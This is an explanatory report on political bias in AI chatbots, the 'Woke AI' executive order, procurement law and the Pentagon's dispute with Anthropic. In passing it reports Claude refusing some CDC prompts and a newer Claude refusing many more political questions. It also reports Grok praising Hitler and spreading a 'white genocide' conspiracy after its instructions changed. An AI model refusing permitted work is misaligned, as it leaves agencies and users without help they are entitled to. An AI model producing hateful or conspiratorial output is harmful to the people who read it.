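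A different test design can also reverse the rankings. In 2026 the company Vetto tested how well models held a neutral position while simulated users with various political views pressed them to agree. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last at 30%. Either result could matter to an agency, depending on how it uses the model. A chatbot that answers single questions from the public needs balanced coverage, while an assistant that staff argue with at length also needs to resist flattery and pressure.

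### What readers see

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked Americans to judge the political slant of language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people the answers in pairs, without naming the models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

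On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford GSB. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Many Democrats also saw a left-wing slant, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. The ratings are still subjective, and a strong partisan may see bias in an accurate answer.

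The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, readers found them more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. An agency could try this itself just by adding an instruction to the system prompt. But the model might also become ambivalent about questions the evidence has settled, and readers who dislike the evidence might see that as an improvement.

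A chatbot could also seem neutral to everyone by giving each user the facts that suit them. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, tested for something like this and linked it to the order's truth-seeking principle. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request for 100 imaginary users with different backgrounds. They measured how similar the answers were, and repeated the requests with a single user to see how much answers varied by chance. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and Grok-4 was the most consistent. The benchmark does not check whether the facts are true, so a model that repeated the same falsehood to everyone would still score well.

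### Why models lean left

In 2024, David Rozado ran political tests on models from many developers and found that they always leaned slightly left, according to The Daily Signal. He cautioned that this was not evidence that companies had deliberately added political preferences. The similar results across rival companies suggest a shared cause, and researchers have proposed several possible causes.

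Training text is the most obvious source of bias. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others accuse of the same bias. This would help explain why Grok still gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test, even though Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. The Decoder adds that xAI may have trained Grok on other chatbots' outputs, which would pass on their tendencies.

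Training also teaches models to rely on journals, public agencies and established news organisations. On vaccines or tariffs, reporting what most experts think can sound left-wing in American politics. But this cannot fully explain left-leaning answers to questions that evidence informs but does not settle. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, and GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy.

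Post-training may add to the lean. Developers train models to be agreeable and avoid harm, and they work especially hard to prevent racist and other hateful outputs. If hateful text on the internet often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions, a model might learn to avoid both, though this is plausible but unproven. Post-training can also push in the other direction. Arya scored as strongly conservative on Brookings' quizzes, although half its answers in the later Post test were left-only. Unless Gab altered Arya between the two tests, these results suggest that changing a model's declared opinions may do little to change the arguments it gives.

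Developers build for users around the world, and public healthcare divides Americans but is uncontroversial in much of Europe. If this were the main reason models appear left-leaning by American standards, they should look roughly centrist by European ones. Brandl's Danish results fit that only partly, since the models landed at the centre or to its left in Denmark too.

Finally, developers may not notice a slant they share. Many leading AI companies are based around San Francisco, and their staff are younger, more educated and more liberal than the American public. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan School of Information argues that companies' decisions while building AI tools can introduce biases that go beyond party politics, and wants companies to be clearer about their values. DeepSeek's result is hard to explain by the views of Californian staff alone, although its models may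 have absorbed similar views from English-language text.

Most of these explanations do not involve anyone intending to favour a party, so the order's ban on intentional bias probably excludes much of the lean that the tests detect.

### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

Training for truthfulness can produce a political lean. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores draft answers so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score truthful statements higher and found that they also tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones.

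This finding could mean that true statements happen to favour the left on some of the issues that divide American parties. It could also mean that the collections of "true" statements used for training are slanted, for example because of the topics their compilers chose. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case a developer that pursues accuracy with the usual data could fail a neutrality test without meaning to.

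A scheme like the Post's can also count an answer as one-sided for reporting the evidence. Suppose an official asks a model whether a new tariff will raise consumer prices, and the model reports the evidence that tariffs usually do. If the scheme treats support for tariffs as the right-wing position, that answer would count as one-sided. Adding a weak counterargument would improve the model's score but make the answer less informative. The political label can also change while the evidence stays the same, since many Republicans opposed tariffs before Trump.

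The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, sensibly proposes that AI systems should be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful opinions about values. This works well for questions such as whether abortion is wrong. It is harder to apply to the minimum wage, where economists dispute the effect on jobs and voters disagree about how many lost jobs a pay rise would justify. A good answer would report the range of estimates and leave the trade-off to the reader. A grader would need to know the economics to check this, because counting left and right arguments would not be enough.

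Factual errors may be a bigger problem for agencies than political bias. Forum AI tested four leading chatbots with more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also reported a 90% failure rate on elections, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it doesn't measure how common bias was.

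### Change since July 2025

Brookings comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its researchers reused the wording of Rozado's 2024 tests and compared the results. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and they found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative in response to politics in Washington. The models had also changed in ways that a left-right score does not capture. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the questions than its predecessor.

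The order probably did not cause Grok's shift to the right. The New York Times compared the versions released in May and July 2025 and found that Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the newspaper's questions. Trump did not sign the order until 23 July, and Musk had already been publicly promising to fix answers he disliked.

OpenAI's 30% improvement is also weak evidence that the order had an effect. The company released GPT-5 about two weeks after the signing, too soon for the order to have shaped much of its training. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits related to political even-handedness since early 2024. The Decoder thought the order had probably prompted Anthropic to publish its test. This is possible, but Anthropic's announcement did not give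 that reason. The order may have made companies more eager to publish bias scores without changing the models much.

The Post ran its test only once, so the test cannot show whether models have changed since the order. It also came before the GSA clause took effect in October 2026, so the results could at most reflect changes that developers made in anticipation of the clause or in response to other agencies' terms.

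A better study would ask the same questions repeatedly over a long period. Researchers led by Sarah Cen did this during the 2024 presidential campaign, asking a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collecting more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Similar tracking from early 2025 could have shown whether answers changed around the signing, the OMB memo or the first contract clauses.

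Even then, researchers would need to separate the order's effect from other changes. Developers replace their models every few months, newer models are often better at detecting and correcting their own slant, and the parties' positions shift too. Researchers could compare companies that want federal contracts with those that do not, such as DeepSeek. If only the first group's models moved towards the centre after July 2025, the order would be a more likely cause, though not a certain one, because developers may train on one another's outputs.

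## May the government buy only models it judges neutral, and how does that affect developers?

The government probably may buy only models it judges neutral, as long as it judges the product it is buying and does not use contracts to punish a company's views or control what the company offers everyone else. Tech Policy Press predicted First Amendment challenges to the order, but no court appears to have ruled on it. For now, the arguments rest on Supreme Court cases about family-planning clinics, charities, a rubbish collector, insurers and social media.

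### The case that the order is lawful

Like any buyer, the government can specify what it wants. An agency that needs a chatbot for tax questions can require accurate answers without political commentary, just as it could when commissioning a printed leaflet. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, writes that the government cannot pass laws that bar certain types of speech, but it can send a message through its spending.

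Under the government speech doctrine, the government can also choose its own message when it is the speaker. Supporters of the order can cite *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that clinic staff could still discuss abortion outside the funded project. A chatbot on an agency's website arguably speaks for the agency in a similar way. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that only staff use, but in that case the agency is choosing what to read, and no company has a right to make the agency read its model's output.

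The order does not restrict private sales, so a developer can sell a neutral model to the Department of Energy and a partisan one to the public. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, concluded that the order is "likely constitutional" and that its principles are reasonable, though imperfectly expressed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025).

### The case against it

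Critics start from the premise that a model's behaviour reflects its developer's editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expressive, and that a state cannot override those choices to impose its own idea of ideological balance. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute joined, argues that the First Amendment also protects an AI developer's design choices.

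The Supreme Court has not decided whether language models legally count as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves moderation to an AI tool. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) describes language models as "in a sense built out of expression" but leaves open whether courts would therefore treat them as speech.

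Even if a model's output were clearly protected speech, that would not defeat the order. An agency can cancel a newspaper subscription even though newspapers are protected speech. *Moody* concerned laws that regulated how companies run their own platforms, while the order governs what agencies buy.

A better argument is that the order favors some viewpoints over others. Samir Jain of CDT told the Washington Post that it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Smolla (2026), a law professor at Vermont, calls the ban on viewpoint discrimination an "uber norm" of free-speech law. If a court treated a model's answers as the vendor's speech, the order's naming of DEI as a dogma would be hard to defend. If it treated them as the government's speech, the government could prefer one view, as it did in *Rust*. The OMB memo also helps the administration, because agencies write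 their contracts from the memo, which dropped the reference to DEI.

*Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reports that Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged companies to fight the order, and that Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, pointed to the lack of clarity about what makes a model biased. Vagueness usually matters less when the government is spending money than when it is punishing people. Partly for that reason, the Supreme Court upheld a loose "decency" standard for arts grants in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). But a vague term makes it easier for an official to reject a vendor for reasons that would be unlawful if stated openly.

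### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits the government's power to make a benefit or contract depend on giving up a constitutional right. The most useful precedent for critics of the order is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required organisations receiving federal HIV/AIDS funds to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck this down because the government may define the programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients profess in work they pay for themselves.

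FIRE, whose brief discussed design choices, applied the same distinction to another Trump policy. The administration may be able to make a conservation charity write "Gulf of America" in official reports for a federal agency, but it risks violating the First Amendment by extending the rule to the charity's other publications.

In AI contracts, this makes the scope of a term more important than the word "neutral". The order sets conditions for models and does not require companies to profess its principles. A term that covers only the version an agency uses resembles the condition in *Rust*, while one that required a developer to change its public chatbot, or to disown DEI as a company, would resemble the condition in the 2013 case.

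In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish collector said that the county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from this kind of retaliation, although judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. It did not decide whether new bidders have the same protection.

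*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) arose after a New York regulator pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress views the officials dislike.

An agency that drops a chatbot because it repeatedly gets unemployment figures wrong is making an ordinary purchasing decision. If the agency drops it because the developer's chief executive criticised the President, *Umbehr* applies. If an official threatens to cancel the contract unless the developer removes the phrase "systemic racism" from its public chatbot's answers, the developer could rely on both *Vullo* and the 2013 decision. The order does not authorise the last two actions, but it gives an official a respectable reason to cite for either.

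### How a federal term can change the public's chatbot

Training a large model is so expensive that developers usually build one base model and adapt it for different customers. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) therefore predicts that changes made for federal agencies will reach everyone. A student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get answers similar to those given to an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

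Whether that happens depends on how the developer complies:

| Method | Extra cost | What it can change | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal system prompt | Very low | Tone, balance and coverage | Federal users |
| Federal content filter | Low | Which topics the chatbot will discuss | Federal users |
| Separately tuned version | High, with new training and tests for each release | Refusals, default opinions and other habits | Federal users |
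| Change to shared post-training | Moderate, but paid once | The same habits | Everyone |

A developer who wants to make a model more neutral can start with the system prompt. Readers in the Stanford and Dartmouth study found models more neutral after a simple instruction, and a developer can remove such an instruction without retraining the model. But an instruction may not fully correct a habit learned in training. Filters are cruder. The Brennan Center cited a ChatGPT filter that blocked questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but let them through when the user added a middle initial.

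Anthropic already makes separate models for the government. US national security agencies have used these models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. According to the ruling, though, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the refusals.

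A large developer can afford to make a separate federal version of its model if the contracts are big enough. A smaller one has more reason to change the model it sells to everyone, or to leave the federal market. A developer late in a training cycle also has more reason to change its shared model, because it can add a federal requirement to a release it has already planned at little extra cost.

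If an agency's tests led a developer to fix false claims about the minimum wage in a model the public also uses, the public would benefit too. But the developer might also remove accurate but unwelcome material from that model to protect a contract, which is dangerous because users would not know that anything was missing.

The Brennan Center thought developers might instruct models to deny the effects of climate change or train them on slanted data. No mainstream developer is publicly known to have done either. The Center also thought companies might advertise their neutrality but change little, which better fits the evidence so far.

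### What developers say they train for

The largest US developers had all promised accuracy or political balance before Trump signed the order, which makes its influence hard to isolate.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. A February 2025 revision instructed models to "seek the truth together" with users and not to pursue an agenda of their own. In its October 2025 post on political bias, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should be objective by default "with the user in control". The post does not mention the order. OpenAI described the research behind the post as a "months-long effort", which does not show whether the work began before the order was issued in July.

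Anthropic published the first version of Claude's constitution, a document of principles for training, in May 2023. Under the much longer version of January 2026, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This version came out a month after the OMB memo, but Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. The constitution covers general-use Claude models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it, so a government version could follow different rules.

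Musk promised a "truth-seeking" AI in April 2023, shortly before launching xAI. Google's Pichai told staff in February 2024, after the Gemini pictures, that the company's AI products had to give people accurate and unbiased information. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides. In August 2025, about two weeks after the order, Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, as an adviser on AI bias. But the appointment was part of a settlement of his lawsuit over false statements by Meta's chatbot.

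None of these companies appears to have publicly attributed a change in its model's political behaviour to the order. They had commercial reasons to make their models more neutral anyway, since about half their potential American customers vote for each party. They also had reasons not to publicize a concession to the White House. MarketBeat reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were largely silent when the order came out and were waiting for detailed guidance.

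### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, fifteen days before the signing, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed new instructions, which had told the bot not to fear offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. In May, Grok had also promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites both episodes as signs that companies, as well as governments, can impose an ideology on a chatbot.

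Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI. In September 2025, GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency.

Signing these agreements did not break the order's rules on contract terms. Both were signed before OMB's December guidance, when the requirement to include the terms in new contracts began, and agencies had to revise existing contracts only where practicable. The Pentagon also gave similar agreements to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it was not singling out Musk's company. The faulty instructions applied to a bot on X, a different product from the one agencies bought.

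The order's choice of examples is harder to defend. Its drafters used incidents from early 2024 and left out a chatbot's praise of Hitler, which had been in the news the month the order was issued. An administration worried about ideological bias in general would have had good reason to include it. The omission supports Jain's complaint that the order is aimed at one side.

The Grok episode also shows a gap in the rules. xAI could say that it never intended the posts and that users had prompted many of them. Either point might put the posts it covers outside the ban on encoded judgments. An agency would then have to rely on the broader requirement that models be neutral tools, or on the truth-seeking principle where Grok had stated something false.

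### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology. Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The dispute was not about the "Woke AI" executive order, although these actions look like enforcement of it.

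Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

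The Pentagon's four-page justification concerned these terms, control over military operations, and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. It also mentioned possible "hidden biases" as a security risk. Neither the justification nor Trump's post cited the Unbiased AI Principles or an answer in which Claude favoured a political party.

Anthropic brought two cases under different statutes, and so far it has won one and lost the other. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but it had also tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Lin held that this went beyond a customer's powers, so the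 more lenient test from *Umbehr* did not apply, and that the government would have lost under that test anyway. She cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over contract terms cannot involve protected speech.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a national-security risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority also found no constitutional violation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. As of 20 November, the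 court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court ruled on Executive Order 14319. Lin's reasoning would still help a vendor whose contract ended after a public quarrel with officials, particularly if the punishment extended to its other customers. It would help much less if an agency bought a different model after the vendor's model failed a bias test. The D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that some judges will defer heavily to the government when it cites national security, but few disputes over a civilian chatbot would involve national security. Rozenshtein, who thinks the order is probably constitutional, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that court. These positions are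 compatible because a government can have the right to set standards for its purchases and still abuse its power over a particular supplier.

### The charge of political pressure

Critics fear that companies will censor themselves even without a formal threat. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if an answer that offended the administration went viral, and noted that Trump had recently threatened SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Musk. One source for Route Fifty's report on the order's wider effects asked not to be named, fearing retribution. R Street, a free-market think tank that praised the AI Action Plan, also saw a risk of government overreach in the order.

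Some critics compare the order with China's rules, which require all public chatbots to avoid content that violates "core socialist values". The comparison is legally weak, because an American company can ignore the order by not selling to the government. It is stronger as a warning that companies may feel pressure to comply if federal contracts become too valuable to refuse.

The administration mainly replies that it is setting a standard for its own purchases. Sacks defended the order as a contract requirement for truthfulness, according to Axios. The order's disclosure route supports this. So does the fact that OMB and GSA later softened the order's terms, which officials determined to dictate a model's politics would be unlikely to do.

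In the Anthropic case, government lawyers denied that they were punishing speech and argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms without saying so publicly. Their lawyer in Washington, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the San Francisco hearing, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. A military that cannot inspect a model has reason to care whether it trusts the supplier, but the Pentagon could have acted on that distrust by ending the contract. Lin also found that Pentagon officials were still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the formal designation,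 and that one had written "we are very close here".

The administration's defence of the order is therefore stronger than its defence of how it treated Anthropic, but vendors have to consider both when they decide how to answer an agency's request. The President called Anthropic "woke" over its limits on weapons and surveillance, so other developers cannot assume that officials will apply the word only to biased answers.
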